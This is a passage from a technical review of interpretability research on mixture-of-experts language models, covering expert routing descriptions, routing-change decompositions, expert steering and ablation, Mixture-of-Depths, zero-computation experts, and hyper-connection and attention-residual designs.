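where sᵢ is the expert's score and τᵢ is the k-th highest score among the other experts. The expert runs if mᵢ is above zero. Lasy and colleagues use gradients to estimate how much each feature raises mᵢ and keep the 45 features that most distinguish the tokens sent to that expert. They then give a language model examples in which a feature was active and the expert ran, along with others in which the feature was active but the expert didn't run. The language model writes a description of when the expert runs.

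One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words about bruises and other injuries, to the last parts of brand names, to electronic components such as diodes, and to code and technical notation. To test their proposal more generally, the researchers sorted the 20 most predictive features of each expert by meaning. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 of about 50 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Features that shared a single coherent subject would fall into one cluster, and randomly assigned features would fall into about 16.6, so experts are very mixed but not random.

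They tested the descriptions by having a second language model use them to predict whether an expert had run in a passage. In each test, the expert had run in 15 of 100 passages. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that were correct with the share of real cases found. The maximum score is 1.

| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict that the expert ran | 0.26 | 0.26 |
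| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Descriptions by the method of *The Expert Strikes Back* | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp was best at every layer tested in both models, but it is still often wrong. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, the predictions found 64% of the passages in which the expert ran, and the expert ran in only 47% of the passages they picked out. The passages without the expert were also relatively easy to rule out, since the expert had not run for any token in them.

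The scores depend on a language model's judgement, which two people checked on 150 examples. They agreed with each other 81% of the time and with the model 86% of the time, so the model seems to be about as reliable as a person at this task.

Routing is more predictable from features than from written descriptions. A linear classifier that received all the active features had an F1 score of 0.73 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b and 0.74 at layer 11 of OLMoE. The classifier predicted routing for individual tokens instead of passages, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that turning features into prose loses useful detail. The classifier scored only 0.44 at layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the autoencoder was also least accurate. Some routing may therefore look unreadable because of the autoencoder's errors.

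The autoencoders also work on the residual stream before attention, while the router scores it afterwards, so the features miss anything that attention adds in that layer. Longer descriptions are more accurate but harder to read. Going from 25 features per expert to 45 added about 90 tokens to each description but only 0.03 to the score. Lasy and colleagues tested two fairly small models, neither of which has shared experts.

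A RouterInterp description says when an expert is likely to run, and nothing in the method measures what that expert contributes.

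## Does sending a token to other experts change the output?

To test how much a model's behaviour depends on which experts it uses, researchers have measured naturally occurring routing changes, forced tokens onto particular experts, and removed experts. The effects range from almost nothing to completely different text, depending on the test and the token.

### Separating a routing change from a content change

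Caruzzo and colleagues studied how routing changes when a prompt gains a worked example. They were interested in self-distillation, a training method in which a model that has seen an example teaches the same model without it. They ran 200 medical questions from PubMedQA and 200 maths problems from GSM8K, each with and without the example.

Let u be the vector that enters an MoE block without the example and gⱼ the gate weight of expert j. Let u′ and g′ⱼ be the same quantities with the example. The routed experts' combined output then changes by

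Σⱼ g′ⱼ Eⱼ(u′) − Σⱼ gⱼ Eⱼ(u)

Adding and subtracting Σⱼ g′ⱼ Eⱼ(u) splits this change exactly into two terms:

A = Σⱼ (g′ⱼ − gⱼ) Eⱼ(u)

B = Σⱼ g′ⱼ (Eⱼ(u′) − Eⱼ(u))

A is the gate term, which applies the new gate weights to the old content. B is the content term, which keeps those weights and changes the experts' input.

Suppose two experts each output a single number. Without the example, their outputs are 10 and 0 and their gate weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so the weighted sum is 6. With it, their outputs are 14 and 2 and their gate weights are 0.5 each, so the weighted sum is 8. Then A is −0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = −1, and B is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. A and B add up to 2, the change in the weighted sum.

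Applying the content change first would give −1.2 and 3.2 instead. In the seven models, the two versions of A had almost the same length, but the difference between them was typically 36–65% as long as A. Measurements of A's length are therefore reliable, but tests of its direction apply only to the version the researchers chose.

B also includes some effects of routing. The vector u′ differs from u both because attention has brought in information from the example and because earlier layers ran different experts. A large B at one layer therefore doesn't mean that routing had little effect across the whole network.

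### How much of the change reaches the residual stream?

Let y be the MoE block's whole output, including any shared expert, and r the residual stream that enters the block. Then

‖A‖/‖r‖ = (‖A‖/‖y‖) × (‖y‖/‖r‖)

Caruzzo and colleagues call the left side "exposure." It equals the routing factor times the block share. The routing factor measures how much the gate change alters the block's output. The table gives the results for the medical questions.

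| Model | Shared path | Routing factor | Block share | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 0.133 | 0.174 | 0.019 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | None | 0.094 | 0.271 | 0.022 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | None | 0.106 | 0.246 | 0.023 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Always on | 0.090 | 0.356 | 0.027 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Gated by the input | 0.085 | 0.464 | 0.036 |
| Gravity-16B-A3B | Always on | 0.098 | 0.470 | 0.044 |
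| OLMoE | None | 0.124 | 0.481 | 0.056 |

These are averages over layers, so the product of the two middle columns doesn't exactly match the last. Across both sets of questions, the routing factor ranged from 0.085 to 0.139, the block share from 0.174 to 0.515 and exposure from 0.019 to 0.061. So at a typical layer, the routing change was about 2–6% of the length of the residual stream.

Qwen3 had the largest routing factor but the smallest exposure, because its MoE blocks add relatively little to the stream. Ranking the models by block share gives almost the same order as ranking them by exposure, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 1.00. This is expected because exposure is the product of block share and the routing factor, and block share varied about threefold while the routing factor varied by only 1.6 times.

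The narrow range of routing factors doesn't extend to all models. Qwen3-235B has as many experts per layer as the smaller Qwen3 and runs the same number of them, but its routing factor was 0.188 on the medical questions and 0.200 on the maths problems. Its exposure was still only 0.030. DeepSeek-V2, with 236 billion parameters, stayed in or at the edge of the original range. A model made by merging four separately tuned ones had a routing factor of at most 0.014, although Caruzzo and colleagues had expected it to be unusually high. The value was probably low because the model's experts came from the same base model and produced similar outputs.

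### Turning down the shared expert

The table shows no obvious difference in exposure between models with and without shared experts, but the models differ in many other ways. A better test is to change the shared expert within one model. Caruzzo and colleagues multiplied the shared expert's output by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 at every block of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Gravity, then remeasured exposure on the medical questions. For this test, they divided by the residual stream after the block instead of before it.

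Exposure rose at every step, from 0.0245 to 0.0395 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 0.0403 to 0.0769 in Gravity. Removing the shared output could shorten the stream, so that the same A makes up a larger fraction of it, or it could make A itself grow. When the researchers kept A at its original value and let only the length of the stream change, exposure rose only to 0.0250 and 0.0406. A itself had grown by 57% in one model and 69% in the other.

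They conclude that shared experts limit routing differences mainly by keeping the routing in the two runs similar. This makes sense if the shared output is much the same with and without the example, since it then makes later routers' input vectors more alike. The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, because A could also grow if the experts' outputs became larger.

A further comparison suggests that the presence of a normal shared output matters more than its exact content. The researchers replaced the shared output with different content of the same size, replaced it with noise of the same size, or reduced it. They compared cases where the blocks' inputs had moved equally far from normal. For the largest movements in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, A was 0.96 times its normal length with replaced content, 1.39 times with noise and 1.55 times with the output reduced. The order was the same in Gravity,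 but there replacing the content also lengthened A, to 1.23 times normal.

Full removal puts the models far outside their normal state, so the gradual rise is better evidence than the end point. Reducing the shared output by a quarter already raised exposure by 12–13%. The pattern was the same on the maths problems in both models. However, exposure rose at every step in only two of the three models the researchers tried. In the third, Moonlight, it rose until a quarter of the shared output remained and fell when they removed the rest. They had decided in advance to stop in such a case, and they based no conclusions on Moonlight.

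This result is consistent with Li, Ma and colleagues' finding that random routing did less harm in their model with shared experts. In both studies, the choice of routed experts had less effect when a shared expert ran alongside them.

### Does the routing change alter the next word?

A small vector can have a large effect, so Caruzzo and colleagues also patched A into the model. They tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 200 medical questions. They recorded A at every MoE block, added it during the run without the example, and counted how often the model's most likely next token changed.

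Adding A changed 3.1–4.0% of these tokens, which was 40–45% of the worked example's effect. Random vectors of the same length changed 58–74% as many tokens as A did. Much of A's effect therefore comes from the size of the disturbance rather than its direction.

Random vectors usually have little effect, so it is striking that A had only 1.54 to 2.05 times the effect of random vectors of the same length. B, the content term, had 5.6 to 80 times the effect of random vectors of its own length. The model evidently got information from the example mostly through what the experts received, and much less through which experts ran.

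This is good evidence that a log of changed experts can make a change in the model look larger than it was. But the study covers only one kind of change, adding a worked example, and the router's response was mild, so we can't infer what would happen if a token went to very different experts. The patches also add up over all layers in a way that may differ from a normal run, and the researchers measured next tokens, not the quality of whole answers.

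### Forcing tokens onto chosen experts

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested much larger routing changes in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For a given kind of token, they found the expert that most often scored highest at each layer. They then added a fixed bonus to those experts' scores during text generation, and the router chose the other seven experts as usual.

They first took colons from Python code, where a type such as "int" should follow, and forced them onto the experts that colons in clock times normally use. The share of digits in the text that followed rose from 8.7% to 79.2%. With randomly chosen experts and the same bonus, it was 1.8%. The forced experts made the model write digits, but not sensible hours and minutes, and the examples include strings like "188108824081".

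Topics were harder to change. The researchers built a path from the experts that process Chinese religious words and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts. English religious words became 7.1 times as likely as with random experts, so the path carried some meaning across languages, but their combined probability was still below 1%. A path for money raised the probability of money words by a factor of 3.6, but the model didn't use them more often in the text it generated. Of the nine topics, only religion and money showed a strong effect.

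Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits appear in the text because writing one makes the model more likely to write another. Forcing only the first generated token raised the share of digits from 8.5% to 21%, and forcing the first four raised it to 60%. Words about religion or money may not reinforce themselves in this way, but the researchers didn't test that directly.

Besides changing which expert ranked first, the bonus gave the forced expert a gate weight of about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for a naturally top-ranked expert, so the other seven experts contributed almost nothing. A smaller bonus was enough to put the forced expert first at every steered layer, but raising it further increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457. Much of the effect therefore came from the unusually high gate weight.

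In a fairer test, the researchers gave the religion experts a nominal weight of 0.42, which became 0.55 after rescaling. This made religious words 3.45 times as likely as normal, with a wide range of 1.44 to 9.82. The effect disappeared at a nominal weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight experts. Random experts never produced it. The choice of expert can therefore matter at nearly realistic weights, but the evidence is weaker than the results with the full bonus suggest.

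The religion path also worked in Qwen1.5-MoE, with a factor of 3.2, but had no effect in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Athmaram and colleagues suspect this is because DeepSeek has small experts and always-on shared experts. Qwen1.5-MoE also has a shared expert, so shared experts alone can't explain the difference.

### Removing a single expert

Forcing a token onto an expert shows what that expert can do, while removing an expert that normally runs shows whether the model depends on it. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, zeroing one expert lowers the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This is a clear case of dependence but an extreme one, since the paper reports no larger change in predictions from zeroing a single expert.

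The model is unusual in ways that favour this result. It has only 76 to 84 million parameters, and its router compresses each vector to 64 numbers and picks the experts whose stored directions are closest to it in angle. Its experts are also much simpler than normal ones. Each reads one direction of the input and adds one fixed direction to the stream, so its effect on the next word is easy to predict. A version with an ordinary linear router could be steered about as strongly, so the simple experts may matter more than the special router.

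The paper also blocked experts by topic. Blocking one expert for time words lowered the probability of those words by 33.7%, and blocking one for place names lowered theirs by 23.2%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts. Blocking random experts also had no effect, but this is a poor control because only about a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer run for each token, so a random one would almost never have run. Blocking another expert that was running would have been a better comparison.

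Ordinary large models provide better evidence that particular experts can matter. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) finds the experts that hold a fact by using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. With the selected experts switched off, GLM-4.5-Air could not answer 69 of 381 questions (18%) in any language, but it could still answer the rest correctly in at least one. As a control, the researchers switched off the experts selected for a different question, which did only slightly more harm than switching off random ones. The method therefore seems to find experts that matter for a particular question.

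*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing what it calls super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 produced repetitive text and destroyed the models' reasoning. The same experts had this role in English, Chinese, maths and code, so their large effect is little evidence of how a model treats one subject differently from another.

### Are experts narrow specialists?

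*The Expert Strikes Back* argues that an expert typically performs one narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. If so, we could often tell what the model was doing from which expert ran. The paper gives three kinds of evidence for this, none of which involves changing the model.

The researchers first trained probes on the neurons of 12 models to detect 58 concepts. A single neuron in an expert usually identified a concept better than a single neuron in a dense model, and the advantage was larger in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts. Like other probe results, this shows only that the information is present.

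*The Expert Strikes Back* then used a language model to label every expert in selected layers of three models. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8 when a second language model used them to recognise text on which the expert was active. This text came from the tokens where the expert made its largest contributions, and half of the test examples were positive. In the RouterInterp comparison, which included ordinary uses of each expert and far fewer positives, labels made by the same method scored only 0.31–0.38. The labels therefore describe an expert's strongest responses much better than its ordinary ones.

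The third test, which the paper calls causal, is the comparison of linear contributions described earlier. In about 80% of cases, the expert didn't run on prompts written for other experts, which is good evidence that the labels help predict routing. But the researchers didn't remove any experts, and the paper itself recommends checking labels with ablations.

The LaTeX expert also shows why an expert's task may be hard to infer from routing. It received a wide variety of tokens, and only its output was distinctive. The researchers scored how much its input and output differed from the layer's average, where 0 means no specialisation and 1 is the maximum. Even with words sorted into 5,000 narrow groups, the score was 0.065 for the tokens it received, compared with 0.349 for the words it promoted.

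Zhou and colleagues suggest how routing can be specialised even when experts handle several subjects. In their six models, 13–23% of experts held 66–83% of the neurons that were important for just one field. The router tended to send text from that field to those experts, which also held neurons for other fields. The router's choice of expert can therefore help identify a text's subject even if the expert doesn't specialise in it.

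### When would other experts have done better?

Yoon and colleagues tested whether the router picks the right experts. They had models solve difficult maths problems and kept only the correct solutions. At each token, in each chosen layer, they took the 32 experts with the highest scores. They drew 32 alternative sets from these by adding random noise to the scores and selecting the top k again, where k is the usual number of experts.

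They then ran the rest of the model with each set and compared the probabilities it gave to the next token in the correct solution. To sort tokens by difficulty, they averaged this probability over the alternatives. The table shows the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's own choice | Best set found |
|---|---|---|---|
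| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or below | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The choice among these sets hardly mattered for most tokens, but for the hardest group, the best set raised the probability of the correct token by 20.4 percentage points. The gain was smaller at the first layer (11.4 points) and a middle one (12.8), where later layers have more opportunity to change the result. The pattern also held at the last layers of three other models, with gains on the hardest tokens of 11.8 points in gpt-oss-20b, 20.8 in OLMoE and 24.9 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had the largest gain, is the only one of these models with shared experts, so the router's choice can still matter when some experts are always on.

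These gains overstate how much a better router could achieve, because the researchers chose the best set after seeing the correct token. Suppose two continuations are equally good and the solution happens to contain the first. Some sets will favour the first and others the second, and the best set in hindsight will always be one that favours the first. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that some tokens may have been lucky samples.

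The router's own choice was the best of the 33 on only 0.8% of the hardest tokens, below the 3% expected from a random pick. Some shortfall is expected because the alternatives are random variations on the router's choice, so that choice should usually rank near the middle and rarely at either extreme. It was in the top ten 36.7% of the time, slightly more often than the 30.3% expected by chance. The router therefore wasn't systematically choosing bad experts for these tokens, but its ranking helped little in finding the best ones.

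### Why training doesn't compare the alternatives

Yoon and colleagues trace this problem to how routers learn. Let C be the model's loss on a token, sⱼ the score of expert j and y the combined output of the selected experts. If the gate weights are a softmax over the selected experts, the gradient is

∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ ∇C · (Eⱼ(u) − y)

for a selected expert, and zero for every other expert. Here ∇C measures how the loss changes with y. Training raises an expert's score if moving the combined output towards that expert's output would lower the loss. An unselected expert never computes Eⱼ(u), so training has no way to find out whether it would have done better on that token.

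In models such as OLMoE, the gradient for an idle expert's score isn't exactly zero. The gate weights come from a softmax over all the experts, so raising an idle expert's score lowers the weights of the experts that run. But this effect doesn't depend on what the idle expert would have produced.

Load balancing doesn't solve the problem either. It can send more tokens to underused experts, but its loss depends only on the router's probabilities and on how often each expert runs, not on how well another expert would have handled the token. A router can still learn about an expert from similar tokens that reach it, so good routing is possible without a direct comparison. The lack of one is most likely to cause trouble on rare or difficult tokens, where similar cases provide little guidance.

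To test whether routing could be improved, the researchers retrained only the last layer's router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters. When a different set of experts gave a lower loss on a difficult token, training made the router favour that set. Both models then solved slightly more problems from two maths competitions at most of the attempt limits tested. The gain was small, but it shows that changing only the routing can affect whole answers.

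It is less clear that the new router fixed the original problem. On solutions from the original Qwen3, the gap between the new router's choice and the best set of experts for the hardest tokens was 21.9 points, up from 19.2 with the old router. The researchers also compared the retrained models only with the originals, so any extra training on correct solutions might have produced some of the improvement.

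### How small averages hide large effects

Sending tokens to different experts can have a small average effect on the loss but a large effect on particular tokens. If it doesn't change the loss on 95 of 100 tokens and raises it by 2 on the other five, the average rise is 0.1.

In Yoon and colleagues' results, the best sets of experts raised the probability of the correct token by about 3.1 points on average across all tokens, but by 20.4 points for the hardest group. The average alternative set gave the correct token almost the same probability as the router's choice, because better and worse sets largely cancelled out. Engmann and colleagues found that usage statistics averaged over many tokens also don't show which experts matter for a particular token.

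The studies also change routing by very different amounts. A worked example shifts the gate weights only slightly, so Caruzzo and colleagues' small effects are compatible with a much larger effect from the best of 32 alternatives. Athmaram and colleagues' strong bonus changes routing even more, almost eliminating the other experts' contributions. Each figure therefore measures the effect of a particular change to routing, not the effect of routing in general.

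Even rare changes can matter when a model generates many tokens. If routing changed 3.1% of tokens independently, a 100-token answer would have a 96% chance of containing at least one change. Many changes would be harmless, such as a synonym, but others could alter the rest of the answer, as the first forced digit did. Caruzzo and colleagues' patches and Yoon and colleagues' comparisons of expert sets measure only the next token, so neither shows how much a change affects later tokens.

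## What changes when the skip connection is itself gated?

A standard transformer has no gate on its skip connections. In some newer designs, a gate can stop a block from adding anything to a token's vector, which leaves the skip connection as that token's only path past the block. Other designs replace the plain addition with learned weights that set how much of each earlier output a layer receives. Researchers studying these designs can also record the gate outputs or weights.

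### Tokens that miss a full expert

A token can skip an expert by accident. To keep the load even, MoE developers often cap the number of tokens each expert processes at once. *MoE++* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sets this cap as a multiple of the expert's expected share of the tokens. Once an expert is full, any further tokens assigned to it go straight to the next block.

Which tokens miss their expert depends on the software. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, note that tokens earlier in the sequence or batch often get priority. The same token in the same sentence could therefore reach its expert in one batch and miss it in another. A log of the router's selections would list the expert both times, so a useful record has to list the experts that actually processed each token.

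### Mixture-of-Depths

Raposo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, turned skipping into a design. Some blocks of a Mixture-of-Depths model have a router with a single list of weights w, which gives a token with vector x the score r = w · x. The C highest-scoring tokens in the sequence go through the block, and the rest skip it:

x′ = x + r F(X) for the C highest-scoring tokens

x′ = x for all others

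Here F includes both attention and the feed-forward network, and X holds the vectors of the selected tokens.

The best version had a router on every other block, and each router let through 256 of 2,048 tokens. The other 87.5% skipped the block, which avoided about 44% of the block passes an ordinary model would make. Letting fewer tokens through made the results worse. One version with 220 million parameters slightly outperformed the best ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation, and its training steps ran more than 60% faster. Models trained with random skipping did far worse, so it matters which tokens skip.

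The researchers chose the 87.5% figure, and the router has to send exactly that share of tokens around the block whatever the text. The figure therefore doesn't show that 87.5% of tokens were easy for the model to process.

A skip may be a sign that the next word is easy to predict. Raposo and colleagues found some support for this in a preliminary analysis, where tokens that went through more blocks tended to have less certain predictions. But a token that skips a block takes no part in its attention, so later tokens can't draw on it there. The router may therefore send a token through the block because later tokens use it, even if its own next word is easy to predict.

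Scores are also compared across the whole sequence, so during training, whether a token takes the skip connection can depend on later tokens, which don't exist yet when the model generates text. The researchers therefore trained a small predictor to predict from the token's own vector whether it would have been selected, and it was right at least 97% of the time.

### Experts that compute nothing

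An MoE model can also include a "do nothing" option among its experts. Raposo and colleagues found that this worked distinctly better than reducing the capacity of ordinary experts and dropping the surplus tokens. They believe this is because the model learns to route tokens to the skip, whereas a dropped token skips only because its assigned expert was full.

Jin and colleagues use three kinds of "zero-computation" expert:

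- A zero expert outputs 0.
- A copy expert outputs its input, u.
- A constant expert outputs α₁u + α₂c, where c is a learned vector and the two weights, which depend on u and sum to one, come from a small gate of their own.

In a block with a skip connection, the stream already carries u, so a copy expert with gate weight g adds a further gu. Only the zero expert leaves the stream unchanged, although the copy expert has been described as the one that skips the layer. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) adds zero-computation experts to Qwen3-30B-A3B after the model's original training. Zero experts gave substantially better results in maths than copy experts. They also kept the block's output close to its original direction, which copy experts clearly changed.

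In MoE++, a constant τ in the load-balancing loss controls how often tokens use these experts. With N_F ordinary experts and N_Z zero-computation experts, balanced routing gives the latter

N_Z / (τN_F + N_Z)

of all selections. With eight ordinary and four zero-computation experts, that is a third if τ is 1 and half if τ is 0.5. As in Mixture-of-Depths, the developers set the average share and training determines which tokens make it up.

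Meituan, the Chinese delivery company, uses the idea in much larger models. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) found that zero-computation experts, which return their input unchanged, lowered the loss at the same amount of computation. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the router fills a fixed number of slots for each token, but some slots can go to these experts. The number of ordinary experts used therefore varies by token. According to Raschka, a Meituan model from November 2026 selects 12 experts from 768 ordinary ones and 128 zero-computation ones. If the router used all of them equally often, the zero-computation experts would fill 1.7 of the 12 slots on average. The actual share could be quite different, since developers can tune it.

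MoE++ also has a skip connection between its routers. Each router adds a learned transformation of the previous router's scores to its own:

sⱼ = Rⱼuⱼ + Wⱼsⱼ₋₁

Here sⱼ is the list of scores at layer j, Rⱼ the router's weights, uⱼ the token's vector and Wⱼ a learned matrix. The scores now depend on earlier scores as well as the current vector. Splitting uⱼ into router-visible and router-blind parts still shows which part of uⱼ can directly affect this router's scores, but two tokens with the same visible part may go to different experts if their earlier scores differed.

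### What does a recorded skip leave out?

When a token skips a Mixture-of-Depths block, its vector passes through unchanged, so the routing record fully captures the block's effect on that token. The record is less complete when an ordinary expert runs, because it omits what the expert computed.

The entry still doesn't describe that vector. Suppose two commas skip the same block, one in a recipe and the other in a court judgment. Earlier attention layers may have added information about ingredients to the first comma's vector and information about a defendant to the second's. Both entries show only that the block left the vector unchanged. Later layers still receive both vectors in full and may rely on them heavily to produce the answer.

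Zero experts should make zero ablation more reliable. During training, these models often process tokens through blocks where an expert contributes nothing, so removing an expert's output is less likely to disrupt later layers.

### Hyper-connections

DeepSeek-V4's parallel residual streams are an example of hyper-connections, which usually have four streams. As before, a layer F updates the streams X as

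X′ = BX + C F(AX)

where A holds the read weights, B the mixing weights and C the write weights. In most versions, the network computes these weights separately for each token.

DeepSeek-V4 uses the manifold-constrained version (mHC), in which each row and each column of B sums to one. The model produces this matrix by making all entries positive and then repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns. Without this constraint, B could enlarge the signal at every step, and an increase of a tenth at each of 100 steps would make the signal grow almost 14,000-fold.

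Because each column sums to one, mixing never changes the total across streams. Suppose two streams hold the values 10 and 2, and each keeps 90% of its content and passes 10% to the other. They become 9.2 and 2.8, which still add up to 12. Constrained mixing can spread content among the streams but can't delete it from their sum, which behaves much like an ordinary residual stream.

The write weights can still enlarge a layer's output, because they can be as large as two in the original mHC. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) reports that this caused extreme values to build up in a model with 314 billion parameters. The developers gradually lowered the maximum weight to one during training.

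### Which of these weights matter?

*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 15-billion-parameter MoE models trained with different parts of the design switched on. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| Read and write weights | Mixing | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | None | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Learned | None | 1.660 | 55.4 |
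| Learned | Constrained (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned | Unconstrained | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Fixed | Constrained | 1.678 | 52.5 |
| Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |

Constrained mixing made almost no difference, whether or not the read and write weights were learned. With fixed weights, this follows from the algebra. Each layer reads the average of the streams and adds its full output to every stream. Constrained mixing doesn't change the average, so each layer adds its output to that average, as in an ordinary transformer.

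So in mHC models, the read and write weights are probably the most worth recording. The comparison can't show this, because Zhang and colleagues trained each version separately. A trained mHC model may still depend on its mixing weights, just as a trained model can depend on a shared expert even if it could have been trained without one.

The weights also show how much of each earlier layer's output reaches a later layer. In an ordinary transformer, every later layer receives every earlier output with a weight of one. With hyper-connections, the output of layer k reaches layer j with weight

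Aⱼ Bⱼ₋₁ … Bₖ₊₁ Cₖ

Without mixing, the direct weight on layer k's output in layer j's input is Aⱼ Cₖ. If layer k writes to two streams with weights 1.5 and 0, and layer j reads them with weights 0.2 and 0.8, the direct weight is 1.5 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.3. A direct weight of zero, which is impossible with plain addition, would mean that layer j receives nothing directly from layer k, though information from layer k could still reach it through the layers in between.

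These weights change fairly predictably from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the write weights of a trained model without mixing up to three steps ahead. The average error was 0.05 when they applied the model's own formulas to the earlier state and 0.01 when they used trained predictors, compared with 0.41 for random weights. Much of a detailed log of these weights would therefore repeat information from a few steps before.

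### Attention residuals

Attention residuals, the other replacement for plain addition, give each layer a weighted average of earlier outputs. If v₀ is the token's embedding and vᵢ the output of layer i, the input to layer l is

α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

Each earlier output vᵢ gets a score wₗ · norm(vᵢ), where wₗ is a learned vector for layer l and norm rescales vᵢ to a standard size. A softmax over these scores gives the weights αᵢ. These weights vary by token because vᵢ does, even though wₗ is the same for every token.

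Each αᵢ corresponds directly to its source, so these weights are easier to interpret than those of hyper-connections. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by treating both designs as forms of memory. Attention residuals append each new output to a growing list, whereas mHC adds it to a state of fixed size.

As with gate weights, a large αᵢ doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution, because the score uses the rescaled output but the sum uses the original one. A record of these weights should therefore include the lengths of the original outputs, though even together they measure only the size of each contribution.

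Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so large models use a block version in which one weight covers the summed outputs of several layers. According to Raschka, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 93 layers in eight groups. One weight can cover about a dozen layers, so the record no longer shows which of those layers, or which experts within them, supplied the content.

A newer variant also lets the replacement for the skip connection carry information between tokens. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes several versions of each earlier output by blending it with the outputs of up to 11 preceding tokens. A record of attention weights would not show this transfer.

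Developers adopt these designs to train models more efficiently. In Qin and colleagues' tests, an ordinary model needed 1.30 times as much computation as mHC to reach the same loss, 1.35 times as much as attention residuals, and 1.58 times as much as their own variant.

### Which models use them?

The table lists some 2026 models that have replaced the ordinary residual stream. The entries for DeepSeek-V4, Motif 3 and AliceAI come from the developers' reports, and the others come from Raschka. Qin and colleagues also say that Kimi K3 uses attention residuals, and Zhang and colleagues confirm the design of Hy4's preview version.

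| Design | Models |
|---|---|
| Constrained hyper-connections (mHC) | DeepSeek-V4, Motif 3, ERNIE 5.5 Flash, a GLM model with 320 billion parameters |
| Hyper-connections without mixing | Tencent Hy4 |
| Attention residuals over blocks | Kimi K3, AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base |

Block shares from different residual designs aren't directly comparable. An ordinary residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it, so each new output becomes a smaller fraction of the total. With attention residuals, each layer receives a weighted average, which doesn't have this built-in growth. An mHC model has four streams, so to calculate a block's share, a researcher has to decide whether to divide by the length of one stream, of all four, or of the combination that the layer reads.

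### Do the streams divide the work?

If each stream carried a different kind of information, we could tell from the read and write weights which kind a layer used. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained an mHC model with four streams and 781 million parameters and studied how its streams differ.

In the middle layers, the streams formed two groups, with similar contents within each group, and by the last layer the groups had largely merged. Patching a single stream from one version of a prompt into another that differed by one word affected the predictions more for streams 0 and 2 than for streams 1 and 3. Stream 2 kept its influence furthest into the network.

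For the main experiment, they set two streams to zero at one layer, while keeping the mixing weights at their original values. They measured the damage as the KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions don't change and grows as they move away from the original. They then restored one of the two streams and calculated

recovery = 1 − (damage with one stream restored) / (damage with both removed)

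The table gives the average recovery over all layers.

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

The streams clearly differ in importance. Restoring stream 1 always helped 16 to 26 percentage points less than restoring its partner. Peng and colleagues highlight streams 1 and 3, which had fairly similar contents but mattered to different degrees. This is good evidence that streams with similar contents aren't necessarily interchangeable.

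They also conclude that streams 0 and 2 are redundant, because restoring either one undid most of the damage. That evidence is weaker, because high recovery alone doesn't show that one stream can replace the other. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Suppose two streams push the model's scores equally far in the same direction and nothing compensates when one is missing. Removing both then shifts the scores twice as far as removing one and does four times the damage, so restoring either one undoes 75% of the damage. The measured values were 81% and 75%, although the changes in this experiment were often too large for the square rule to hold exactly.

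The results do suggest that the streams' contributions overlap. If the damage from removing two streams were the sum of the damage from removing each, the two recoveries for a pair would add up to 100%, but they add up to between 138% and 155% for every pair. Peng and colleagues also found no pair in which restoring the predictions required both streams, as it might if each held half of some essential information.

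All of these results come from one small and fairly weak model. It passed a basic knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so the researchers measured changes in its predictions instead of its accuracy. Larger models may divide the work among their streams more cleanly.

### Do the weights make the bypass readable?

Learned weights make the bypass easier to trace. A researcher can calculate how strongly each earlier output, or at least each block of outputs, enters a given layer, and find layers that barely use some of them. Plain addition gives every earlier output a weight of one, so its weights don't show these differences.

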